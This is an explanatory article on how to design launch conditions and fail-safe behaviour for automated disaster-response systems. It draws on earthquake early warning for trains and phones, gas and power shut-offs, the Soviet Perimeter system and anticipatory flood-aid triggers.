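# Launch conditions and fail-safe design for AI systems that act during disasters

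## What these systems do and how they go wrong

Some automated systems spend nearly all their time reading sensors and waiting for a disaster. When one comes, they warn the public, brake trains, close valves or cut the power, with little or no human decision in between. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies of such technology. They define emergency response automation as the use of sensors, data processing and decision software to start and carry out emergency measures with very little human involvement, though elsewhere they also apply the term to software that only supports a human decision. A person can notice when a system's advice makes no sense, but when the system acts alone, safety depends on the trigger condition, the full rule that determines when a waiting system starts to act.

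Artificial intelligence can do three different jobs in these systems. A detector, such as a neural network that finds smoke in camera pictures, reads sensors or images and estimates whether the disaster is happening. A decider chooses whether to respond and how. An actor carries out the response. An AI agent, meaning a program that plans its own steps and uses other software to take them, could in principle call out repair crews and reroute supplies. A system can easily use AI for one job and not the others. For example, a learned detector can feed a one-line rule that closes an ordinary valve, and that system raises very different safety questions from an agent that controls a whole gas network.

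### From the first wave to the brakes

Earthquake early warning systems cover the whole chain from sensor to action, and engineers have timed it to the second. An earthquake's primary waves, or P-waves, travel fastest but shake the ground only weakly. Its secondary waves, or S-waves, arrive later and do far more damage. Electronic messages travel faster than both, so a sensor near the source can warn a city farther away. Mexico opened the first public system in 1991, according to an Associated Press report that WTOP carried in June 2026, and the United States, Japan, Turkey, China, Italy and Taiwan now have systems too.

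The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for the US West Coast, with state and university partners. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* (2019) is a thought experiment that replays the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 as if ShakeAlert had been running, using data from a 2019 earthquake of similar size. The epicentre is about 90 km south of Oakland, and the trains in the scenario belong to BART, the commuter railway of the San Francisco Bay Area.

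| Seconds after the earthquake begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | P-waves reach the nearest seismometers; software locates the earthquake, puts its magnitude at 5.5, predicts the shaking and issues a message |
| 9 | BART's computers receive the message and start to slow every train |
| 12 | Phone apps show the alert |
| 16 | Phones receive the government's wireless emergency alert |
| 30–35 | The strongest shaking reaches San Francisco and Oakland |

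About 20 seconds of braking is enough to be useful. BART's chief engineer told a newspaper that a train could slow from 72 to 32 miles per hour in that time, Insurance Journal (2012) reported. BART supervisors used to decide whether to radio drivers to brake. An automatic speed command now slows trains without anyone's approval, which "removes human response time", according to BART's *October 16* (2025), a notice about an earthquake drill.

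The magnitude estimate is the weak point. In the USGS replay, it rises from 5.5 at 8 seconds to 6.0 at 12 seconds and 6.3 at 22 seconds, but never reaches the true magnitude of 6.9. The trains brake on the first estimate, which is the least accurate, because waiting for a better one would use up the warning time.

The system performed less well in a real earthquake of about that size, a magnitude 7.0 that struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California in December 2024, with few sensors nearby. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, found that the system's first estimate took 15 seconds and gave a magnitude of 5.6 and a location 10 km off. Data from most stations arrived in under 2 seconds, so data transmission was not the main cause of the delay. The longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55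 seconds, depending on location.

Italy has built an earthquake warning system that brakes high-speed trains automatically. *The first Earthquake Early Warning System for the high-speed railway in Italy* (Colombelli, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) describes its 20 stations along the 200 km line from Rome to Naples. When the ground moves at a station, software first checks 1.5 seconds of signal to rule out a passing train. It then measures the first few seconds of the P-wave and predicts the peak ground acceleration. If the prediction exceeds a set value, a trackside device reports an emergency to the signalling system. The trains receive the order by radio and brake without waiting for the driver. Only the threatened stretch of line closes. In replays of recorded earthquakes, the first alert came 3 to 10 seconds after the first station detected a P-wave. The system uses fixed equations throughout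 and no machine learning.

### What present systems do, and how much of it is AI

These systems are most widely used to warn people. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as seismometers. A phone lying still can detect a P-wave with the sensor that rotates its screen, and a server checks whether many phones in the area detected the same thing. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports 790 million alerts for more than 2,000 earthquakes. In the Turkish earthquake of April 2025, the first alert went out 8.0 seconds after it began, which left no time for a person to approve the alert.

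Other systems protect equipment. USGS's *ShakeAlert* lists fire-station doors that open before they can jam, and lifts and cranes that stop or park in a safe position. These also act on their own, and most do little harm if they act unnecessarily.

Errors have worse consequences in shut-off systems. The Californian utility PG&E has set its power lines in fire-prone areas to switch off within a tenth of a second when they detect a fault, such as a fallen branch. PG&E's *Wildfire Safety Outages* says the more sensitive settings can also cause outages. According to the company, as reported by The Plumas Sun (2025), the settings protect 1.8 million customers and helped to cut reportable ignitions in 2024 by more than 72% compared with the 2018–2020 average. The figure compares different fire seasons, so weather may explain some of the drop.

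AI is mostly used to advise dispatchers, and people still send the crews. *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a survey by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, includes a project called AIDERS that analyses pictures and data from drones to support decisions during a response. Parametric insurance, by contrast, pays automatically. The money is due once a measured quantity such as wind speed passes the value in the contract, whether or not anyone has inspected the damage, though somebody usually has days to check the reading.

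The ITU survey is also the best guide to how far AI has got. Many of its use cases apply AI to detecting or forecasting hazards, but none shows AI helping to transmit warnings or tell people how to respond. The survey collects projects, so it may well miss commercial products, but other recent work is consistent with its findings. According to *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026), people in monitoring centres remain responsible for decisions, and machine learning directs their attention. *Toward an AI-Enhanced Near-Real-Time Earthquake Cataloging System* (Zhou, Tam and colleagues, 2026) describes learned models that mark wave arrivals for southern California's earthquake catalogue, where a mistake would not trigger emergency action such as stopping trains. *SeisMamba* (2026) presents a model that estimates magnitude from a single station,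 and concludes that it still needs validation in a full early-warning system. At a panel that ADF Magazine reported in June 2026, disaster specialists said governments hesitate to rely on AI and experts still have to interpret its answers.

The systems that act alone today are mostly simple, and those that rely heavily on AI mostly advise people. The worry is what happens when builders let AI-heavy systems act alone.

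### Two ways to be wrong

A false activation happens when a system acts but the disaster it was built for is not happening. In December 2025, for example, ShakeAlert announced a Nevada earthquake that had not occurred. A missed activation happens when the system fails to act in a disaster, or acts too late to help. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call these errors of commission and omission, and count them among the most consequential weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure.

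The worst documented miss was by Android's earthquake alert system. In February 2023 it estimated the magnitude of a 7.8 earthquake in Turkey at 4.5 to 4.9, and it sent only 469 of the loud alerts that override a silenced phone, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. It could have sent 10 million, according to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025). It sent half a million quieter notices instead. Every component was presumably running, but the rest of the system acted on the wrong magnitude estimate.

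A more sensitive trigger would miss fewer disasters but raise more false alarms, because harmless events and disasters produce overlapping readings. On the Rome–Naples line, trains shake the sensors hundreds of times a day. The software scores each signal by its frequencies, since trains shake the ground faster than earthquakes do, but Colombelli and colleagues found no score that cleanly separates the two. Wherever engineers set the threshold, the software will mistake some trains for earthquakes or some earthquakes for trains.

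Acting sooner can also mean more false alarms. JR East, which runs bullet trains in eastern Japan, changed how its system estimates magnitude from the first second of the P-wave. Keyaki and Ono (2025), in *Improving the Earthquake Early Warning System and Operation Control after Earthquake*, replayed three years of earthquakes through the new formula. In 13 cases where a P-wave alarm had cut the trains' power, the average time from detection to power cut fell from 3.9 seconds to 1.3. The number of earthquakes that raised an alarm rose from 60 to 72. The extra twelve had set off no alarm under the old settings, not even the one for strong shaking, so they look like needless stops. JR East accepted this and switched to the new formula in February 2024, which its president called a "decision that further prioritizes safety", Nordot reported. The railway already stops about 20 times a year for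 earthquakes, so four more a year may well be acceptable. Four extra power cuts a year would be harder to accept at a hospital.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. On the Italian line, 65% to 85% of the station-by-station predictions for earthquakes strong enough to matter were right at the first alert, depending on the settings. Five seconds later, 80% to 93% were right. But a high-speed train travels several hundred metres in those five seconds, and an alert that comes too late counts as a miss.

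The other route is to improve the software. Over three years, Google halved the typical error of its first magnitude estimate, from 0.50 to 0.25. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and 99% precision for the Turkish earthquake of April 2025. If those terms have their usual meanings, the system missed few users and sent very few needless alerts. But that earthquake had a magnitude of 6.2, so the results are little evidence of how the system would perform in another magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

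### Why disasters are hard for automation

A spam filter makes millions of decisions a week, so its owners soon learn how often it is wrong. A disaster system faces too few disasters for its owners to learn this the same way. The Italian railway system ran live from March 2020 to January 2022, during which nine earthquakes occurred near the line, the largest of magnitude 3.4. It correctly ignored all nine. This is decent evidence that the system doesn't trigger when it shouldn't, but it doesn't show that the system will stop trains in a large earthquake. To test that, the engineers replayed recordings of 56 earthquakes from other stations in central Italy, with train noise mixed in, because the line had no large collection of real recordings. The worst case they considered, a very large earthquake close to the track, occurs about once in 2,000 years.

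The rare events also differ in kind from the common ones. Conventional seismic methods tend to underestimate the largest earthquakes, so USGS has added satellite-positioning data to ShakeAlert, and *Detecting earthquakes in noisy real-time GNSS data with deep learning* (2026) explores learned models for reading that data. A detector trained only on small and medium events has the same problem more severely, because its training data includes no extreme ones. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that under new conditions an automated system may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

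Disasters can also damage the system itself. Sensors, phone masts and motorised valves all need power, and PreventionWeb's *California earthquake puts early warning system to the test* describes a magnitude 6.4 earthquake that knocked out power and water to thousands of people. Sensors also produce spurious signals, which are readings that look like the disaster but arise by accident. One station did so during the Cape Mendocino earthquake, and by luck the error kept the estimated location close to the true one. Liu and colleagues list weak design for such partial failures and too little testing under uncertainty among the gaps in the field.

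These systems have hardly any time to check a puzzling reading, whereas a person could call someone. In the Loma Prieta replay, ShakeAlert had 8 seconds to detect the earthquake, estimate its magnitude and issue an alert. PG&E's power lines have a tenth of a second to shut off.

### An invented example: the gas shut-off

A hypothetical case with made-up numbers makes these difficulties easier to compare. A district of 100,000 homes has an automatic gas shut-off. Sensors measure the shaking, and a controller decides whether to close valves that stop the gas before broken pipes can feed fires. Damaging shaking occurs once every 50 years on average. Each shut-off costs $5 million, because crews must go from home to home to restore the supply and relight appliances. Leaving the gas on in a damaging earthquake causes $200 million in fire losses that a shut-off would have avoided.

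Tokyo Gas has about 4,000 seismometers and has divided its low-pressure pipes into blocks of roughly 40,000 customers, so that it can stop the gas where damage is heavy and keep it flowing elsewhere. It aims to do this within ten minutes, which is much longer than a railway has to respond. *10分でガス供給を止める!* ("Stop the gas supply in ten minutes!"), published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), profiles the engineer behind the system.

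In the invented district, fires would cost $200 million every 50 years if the shut-off never worked. A shut-off that caught every damaging earthquake but also closed the valves wrongly once a year would prevent those fires, but the district would spend $250 million over the same period on relighting after false activations. That is $50 million more than the fires would cost with no system.

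## Deciding which actions may start automatically

A better trigger condition would prevent some of the false activations in the hypothetical gas district, but the designer first has to decide whether the system should close the valves automatically at all. The designer has to make the same decision for every other action the system could take.

### Four ways to do harm

Designers can start by listing the system's possible actions and asking, for each one, what happens if the system takes it wrongly, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or place, or stops too soon. These questions are the core of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in systems where software, machines and people control one another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) applies them to an aircraft's automatic brake, which can fail to brake after landing, brake during take-off,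 brake too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Each entry in the list of actions has to name a context, because the same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Braking, for example, helps an aircraft stop safely on landing but may wreck it on take-off. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would have left a command out of the design if it were dangerous in every context.

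The table below does the same for three actions the gas system could take. The district, its dollar figures and the entries are invented.

| Action | Not taken | Taken wrongly | Wrong time or place | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valves | Broken pipes feed fires: $200 million | Crews relight 100,000 homes: $5 million, and the homes are cold meanwhile | Valves close after the fires have started, or close in an undamaged area while a damaged one keeps its gas | A valve sticks half-way and gas still flows, or valves stay shut for days after crews have found the pipes sound |
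| Reopen the valves | Homes stay cold although the pipes are sound | Gas flows into broken pipes, or into appliances whose flames have gone out | Gas returns before crews have checked every home | Pressure stays too low to keep flames alight |
| Call out repair crews | Homes wait longer for gas | Crews lose a shift | Crews go to the wrong area | Crews leave before they have relit the last homes |

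Reopening the gas valves may be more dangerous than closing them, although closing them gets most of the attention. People can keep the decision to reopen them, because the gas doesn't need to come back on in the first minutes of an earthquake. Calling out crews is close to harmless, so the system may as well do it at once. The hardest decision is whether to let the system close the valves automatically.

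STPA is deliberately a worst-case analysis. Leveson and Thomas don't let an analyst strike out an entry because some safeguard, such as each home's own gas tap, would probably catch the problem, and they don't consider how likely the worst case is. That makes the method good at finding failures but little help in ranking them, since a cold house and a burning one each get a cell. They call their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but that claim covers only the types, so an analyst can fill every cell and still overlook the hospital that heats its boilers with the same gas.

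The method also identifies failures in which nothing breaks. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. The software checked for signs that the aircraft was on the ground: 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. The software worked as designed, but its trigger condition caused a missed activation. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

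A learned component rarely breaks the way a valve does, but an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that older methods of hazard analysis work best when engineers can trace an accident to a faulty part. Barrett and colleagues applied STPA only to a simple control loop, and left systems with several AI agents, or with people and AI sharing control, for later work.

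AI agents also raise a more basic problem. The analysis begins with a list of actions, but an agent that writes its own plans and can call any software it finds has no such list. A designer who wants to use such an agent has to restrict it to a fixed set of commands first, then analyse those commands.

### Which way is safe

An engineer who finds a harmful entry in the table often chooses a fail-safe design, in which a fault puts the system into its safe state, where it does least harm. Japanese bullet trains are an example. According to SPA Risk's *Best Practices for Earthquake Early Warning* (2020), an alarm shuts off the power at the substation, and the loss of power triggers the emergency brakes on all moving trains. An ordinary power failure should therefore stop the trains too, which is acceptable because a stopped train is usually safe.

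Whether stopping a train is safe depends on where it stops. Metrolink, southern California's commuter railway, can order its trains to stop just outside tunnels, bridges and overpasses, according to *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning in Rail Systems*, a case study from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES).

Neither leaving gas, electricity and water on nor shutting them off is reliably safe. If a district loses gas in January, homes get cold, and some residents will heat them with something more dangerous. A power cut stops home medical equipment, water pumps and phone masts. SPA Risk describes a valve that closes a reservoir's outlet during an earthquake to keep the water from draining away through broken pipes. If the pipes are intact, the valve cuts off a working supply, possibly while firefighters need it.

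Designers can decide whether the valves should stay open or close when the controller fails by comparing the expected loss from each state, assuming the failure happens on an ordinary day and the state lasts until the repair. In the invented district, failing with the valves closed costs $5 million. Failing with them open costs $200 million, but only if a damaging earthquake comes before the repair. With one such earthquake in 50 years and a repair that takes a day, the chance of that is about 1 in 18,000, and the expected loss is about $11,000. The valves should therefore stay open when the controller fails.

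That arithmetic assumes that faults and earthquakes are independent, but shaking breaks controllers and cuts their power. The controller must therefore also keep working during the earthquake, on batteries, with a second controller ready if the first one fails. This is called fail-operational design, in which a system keeps working through a fault because stopping would do harm. It costs more than fail-safe design, which is enough if the system can fail into a state that stays tolerable for the whole repair, whatever happens outside in the meantime. The owner has to pay for fail-operational design if neither state meets that condition.

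In a fail-deadly design, which is used in nuclear strategy, a failure triggers the destructive action. If killing a country's leaders would itself trigger retaliation, an enemy has less reason to kill them. This only works on an opponent who knows about the arrangement and can decide not to attack. Deterrence cannot prevent an earthquake, so a disaster system has no use for fail-deadly design.

### What a system may do on its own

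An action is a good candidate for automation when a person would have too little time to decide, someone can undo the action quickly, and a false activation would do only as much harm as the owner and the public can accept. Lack of time alone is not enough, because it also keeps people from catching a mistake.

USGS puts similar limits on pilot partners, the organisations that test automated actions with ShakeAlert data. *Access ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, a guide from SDAO, an association of Oregon's local service districts, gives the conditions. A pilot must tolerate false, missed and late alerts, as well as wrong estimates of the shaking. It must be fast enough to be useful and testable with ShakeAlert's test messages. Its actions "cannot have the potential to result in injury, damage, or loss". Organisations that only want to evaluate ShakeAlert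 must not take any action.

Taken literally, the rule about injury and loss would exclude nearly every automatic action, since even hard braking can knock over a standing passenger. USGS presumably means that a needless activation must not do serious harm. The gas shut-off would still fail this test, because the $5 million cost of relighting, an invented figure, would count as a loss under either interpretation.

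Tolerating missed alerts is also a demanding condition, because an owner can't drop other precautions and rely on a warning. SPA Risk noted in 2020 that the format of California's alerts had changed as often as every two months, and that an earthquake could strike while a railway was still updating its software.

Actions differ a good deal on these criteria:

| Action | Time to decide | How to undo it | Harm from a false activation |
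|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop a train | Seconds | Drive on slowly and check the track | A delay |
| Open fire-station doors | Seconds, and the doors need roughly 7 to 20 seconds to open | Close them | Almost none |
| Send lifts to the nearest floor | Seconds | Return them to service after a few minutes | A short wait |
| Switch off power before dangerous winds | Hours or days | Inspect the lines, then restore power | Homes, clinics and phone masts lose power |
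| Close the gas valves (invented) | Minutes | Visit 100,000 homes | $5 million and cold homes |

Opening fire-station doors and stopping lifts at the nearest floor are easy to justify as automatic actions. According to SPA Risk, a large daytime earthquake in a city could leave 20,000 people stuck in lifts between floors when the power fails, and rescuers could need days to free them all. A needless stop delays passengers by a few minutes.

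Automatic braking also seems suitable for trains, judging by BART, where false alerts had caused no significant delays. Metrolink still introduced it cautiously, starting in September 2021 with messages on one line that only informed the drivers, who had to brake by hand. The system began braking trains on that line automatically in May 2022, according to Cal OES. Metrolink also chose its shaking thresholds so that needless stops would be infrequent.

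There is little case for letting a machine start a preventive power shut-off. Californian utilities switch off lines when forecasters expect winds that could spread a fire. The forecast gives people time to decide, and a needless shut-off is certain to do widespread harm. PG&E's fast settings for line faults are a better candidate for automatic action. They cut power within a tenth of a second, faster than any person could act, and a needless cut should affect far fewer customers than a regional shut-off.

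The gas shut-off is an intermediate case. Tokyo Gas allows itself ten minutes, which may be enough time for a person to look at the readings. Crews can reverse a closure, but only house by house. How much harm is tolerable depends partly on the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. A designer can also limit the action enough to qualify for automatic start. Tokyo Gas, for example, can close a single block of pipes, which leaves crews far fewer homes to relight.

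### Perimeter, the extreme case

The Soviet Union built a system that met the time criterion but failed the other two. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was meant to ensure that the country could retaliate against a nuclear attack even if the attack had killed its leaders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes it as a communication system built around command missiles. Once in flight, these missiles would send the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

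The best-known account of its trigger condition comes from the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on the system. As Thompson (2009) reported it, a launch required four things:

1. A high official had switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
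3. The links to the General Staff's war room were dead. If they still worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give the order.
4. Whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who now held the authority to launch, decided to use it.

Podvig describes a similar sequence and what came before it. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels but did not order a launch. This command was an arming condition, a separate requirement that must be met before the trigger condition can have any effect. It also authorised a reserve command post to launch, provided the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the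 General Staff's central command post were gone.

In both accounts, people decide at the beginning and at the end, though the final decision may not have been much of a choice. Thompson pictures a soldier alone underground, with every sign that the enemy has destroyed his country, working through a checklist he has trained to follow. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

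Former officials disagree about whether the system could ever have launched with no person involved. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted around the end of the Soviet Union. General Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, judged them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted the work. Several others said an automatic trigger had been deployed, for use only in a crisis.

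Podvig relies instead on Soviet documents, which show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have announced it to the enemy when they switched it on. The idea got too little support from the leaders, and the command system never operated that way. Documents are better evidence than memories here, but both could be right if engineers built an automatic mode that nobody turned on. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. It is also unclear how the system works today. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place, on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*).

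Perimeter had a serious argument in its favour. A leader who received a warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation was assured, and so had less reason to launch at once on what might be a false alarm. But waiting helps only if the system assesses the situation correctly. RAND, the US research organisation, lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats a concern from Thompson's article that an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut might coincide. Together they could shake the seismic sensors, raise the radiation readings and cut the lines to Moscow. For the Soviet command system as a whole, the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a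 large asteroid, according to an interview that Podvig conducted in 2002, but no test could have shown that they had achieved this.

In Perimeter, a dead line counted as evidence that the people at the other end were dead. A gas controller that closes its valves whenever it loses contact with the control room relies on the same kind of inference. Suppose every damaging earthquake in the invented district cuts that line. Closing the valves when the line goes dead would then save $195 million once in 50 years, after the cost of relighting. But ordinary line faults would also close the valves, at $5 million each, so 39 of them would cancel the saving. One severed cable every 15 months would be enough to reach that number in 50 years.

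## Writing the trigger condition

Once the gas company decides to let its valves close automatically, an engineer has to specify exactly when they close, in terms that a controller can apply and a reviewer can check.

After a magnitude 6.1 earthquake in 1965, Japan's railways installed seismometers every 20 to 25 km along the Shinkansen, the bullet-train line. They stopped trains when horizontal ground acceleration exceeded 40 gal, a trigger condition that fits in one sentence. *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (Minson, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule and its results. One gal is one centimetre per second squared, so 40 gal is about 4% of gravity, which is too weak to damage track. In past Japanese earthquakes, track damage was concentrated above 120 gal. Stopping trains at 40 gal gives them more time to slow down before they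 reach broken rails.

The low limit also causes many needless stops. Minson and colleagues applied both numbers to a simulated 1,000 years of earthquakes around BART, assuming perfect sensors. The system would order trains to stop about once a year, and in 78% of those cases no part of the track would shake hard enough to be damaged.

Anyone with the seismometer's record can check whether the 40 gal rule should have stopped a train. But a rule that short leaves out details such as how many seismometers must agree and who may start the trains again.

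### The ten parts

A complete trigger condition begins with the measured quantity and how the software calculates it. If a specification lists only "acceleration", two engineers can build systems that respond differently to the same tremor. Japanese engineers, for example, restricted the Shinkansen's acceleration readings to vibrations between 0.5 and 5 cycles per second, presumably to exclude faster shaking from trains and machinery.

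The quantity needs a threshold, or someone has to judge every reading. Even a numerical threshold can be misread. ShakeAlert predicts shaking on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, which grades the shaking at a place by its effects on people and buildings. According to McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, the line for intensity 3 on ShakeAlert's maps marks a predicted median intensity of 2.5. An engineer who took the label literally would expect a smaller alert area than the system produces.

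A trigger condition has to specify where the sensors measure and where the system acts. Otherwise, shaking at one edge of a district could cut off gas to homes at the other. For the first 5 seconds, ShakeAlert only alerts people within 100 km of the earthquake, because an early magnitude estimate from a few stations may be too high and would send alerts much too far. After that, it removes the limit and uses the latest estimate.

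Duration is how long a reading must stay above the threshold. If the condition omits it, a single knock or electrical spike can set the system off. Corroboration is the agreement required between sensors, and it protects against one broken instrument. According to ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms, the fastest one, EPIC, needs P-wave detections from at least four stations and from 40% of the stations nearby.

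A rule that requires sensors to agree also has to define which readings are reliable enough to count. In December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a Nevada earthquake that never happened. Five seismometers contributed to the error, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, a fourth was faulty, and a fifth picked up city noise. The software put the magnitude at 5.9, high enough for every public alert channel.

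Without an arming condition, the system could act while a crew is drilling next to a sensor. Authority determines who or what may issue the order and who may change the trigger condition. If the designer does not specify this authority, a test message or an order from an outsider might close the valves. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) applies both an arming condition and authority to the release of money. According to a guide to cholera programmes in the online library MEDBOX, the senior UN official in the country and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator must both have endorsed the plan, and the agreed trigger must then have occurred.

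The controller, like an AI agent, has to be limited to a fixed list of commands, or it could take steps that nobody has analysed.

The last two parts are expiry and reset. A closing order without an expiry time could sit in a queue and reach the valve after crews have restored the gas. The trigger condition itself can also go out of date as a pipe network or a river changes. The Bangladesh Red Crescent asked to keep using its existing flood protocol in 2026 only until 31 October, in a request published by IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Reset determines how a system that has acted goes back to waiting. If nobody specifies it, the system might act again at every aftershock, or stay inactive and miss a second earthquake.

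### Why ShakeAlert uses both magnitude and intensity

ShakeAlert's delivery thresholds require an earthquake to meet both a minimum magnitude and a minimum local intensity. The table gives these minimums for each channel. Most of the numbers come from ShakeAlert's *FAQ*, dated June 2021, and the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* still gives the same values for phone apps and wireless alerts. For Android, the table uses the newer levels from Google's *Android early earthquake warnings*.

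| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Predicted intensity where the user is | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless emergency alerts | 5.0 | IV (light) or more | Phones in the area receive a government message |
| Phone apps such as MyShake | 4.5 | III (weak) or more | The app gives a warning in sound and pictures |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | III–IV | A notification appears; a silenced phone stays silent |
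| Android "Be Ready" | 4.5, and the earthquake must be "significant" | IV | The alert may override Do Not Disturb |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | V (moderate) or more | The screen lights up and the phone plays a loud sound |
| Loudspeakers and sirens in institutions | 4.0 | III or more | People hear or see a warning |
| Machine-to-machine messages | 4.0 | III or more | Trains slow, lifts stop, valves close |

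Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, so each earthquake has one magnitude, but its shaking intensity varies from town to town. SDAO's *Earthquake magnitude vs shaking intensity* compares magnitude to the strength of a light bulb and intensity to the light that reaches a given spot in the room.

A system that used magnitude alone could not determine which areas to warn. According to ShakeAlert's event report, when a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, the system predicted intensity 4 in Carson City, Reno and South Lake Tahoe, but only 3 in Sacramento, 223 km away. Wireless alerts go to areas with a predicted intensity of 4 or more, so Sacramento was outside the alert area, though it would have been included under the lower threshold for apps.

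A trigger based on intensity alone would send many alerts too late to be useful. A small earthquake can noticeably shake only towns near the epicentre, and the shaking usually reaches them before the alert does. Setting a minimum magnitude removes many of these alerts. McGuire and colleagues found that ShakeAlert's partners could raise the minimum to about 5.5 without worsening the system's performance in large earthquakes.

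Earthquake alerts can reach people outside the danger area. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off well over a million alerts, including in Oakland and Berkeley, where most people felt nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes this to MyShake's low intensity threshold. A USGS scientist explained that the low threshold gives people nearer the epicentre more time to react, but also extends the alert to people who may never feel the earthquake. Seismologists call such alerts precautionary. An alert in Oakland was a false activation if the trigger condition defines the disaster as damaging shaking where the alert is received, but not if it defines the disaster as the earthquake itself.

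Machines act on ShakeAlert's messages too. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, in San Diego County, halted three Metrolink trains in April 2025. The FAQ also lists closing gas valves among the actions ShakeAlert can start, but the minimum threshold for machines, magnitude 4.0 with weak shaking, would be a poor trigger for closing them. Many people wouldn't notice shaking that weak, and each closure would cost $5 million in the invented district. An owner can choose a higher threshold, however.

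### A trigger that works over days

Humanitarian agencies write trigger conditions for much slower disasters. In anticipatory action, they agree in advance which forecast will release money before a flood, drought or storm does most of its damage. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports that 146 activations in 54 countries released almost $120 million in 2025.

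These plans often have two steps. A readiness trigger puts the agencies on standby so they can move supplies or check recipient lists. A later activation trigger starts the aid. A false alarm at the first step wastes some preparation, but no cash has gone out to households yet.

The United Nations and its partners have published such a plan for monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The readiness trigger in Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* specifies four of the ten parts:

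- The measured quantity is the forecast flow of water, ten days ahead.
- The threshold is a chance of more than 50% that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second, which happens about once in five years.
- The place is the Bahadurabad gauging station.
- The duration is three days.

The forecast may come from GloFAS, a global flood model, "and/or" from the model of Bangladesh's own flood forecasting centre. This wording leaves it unclear whether the agencies should go on standby when only one model predicts the flood. Companion work on the pilot, Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, suggests that GloFAS was the model that mattered, because it was the only openly available one that could predict, ten days ahead, whether the flow would stay above the threshold for three consecutive days. People with days to confer can resolve this ambiguity,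 but a gas controller would have to follow whichever reading its programmer had chosen.

The plan has since been activated twice, in 2020 and 2024, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which issued a revised version in 2025. Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) still describes the readiness trigger as a 50% chance in a ten-day forecast. South Asia Times' *Early Warning* reports that on 4 July 2024 CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alerts, and that aid arrived within five days, before the worst flooding. It puts the number of people helped at about 430,000, while the Financial Protection Forum gives 478,140. Two activations are too few to show how often the trigger misses a flood or raises a false alarm, but they show that money can move quickly when people have agreed on the conditions beforehand.

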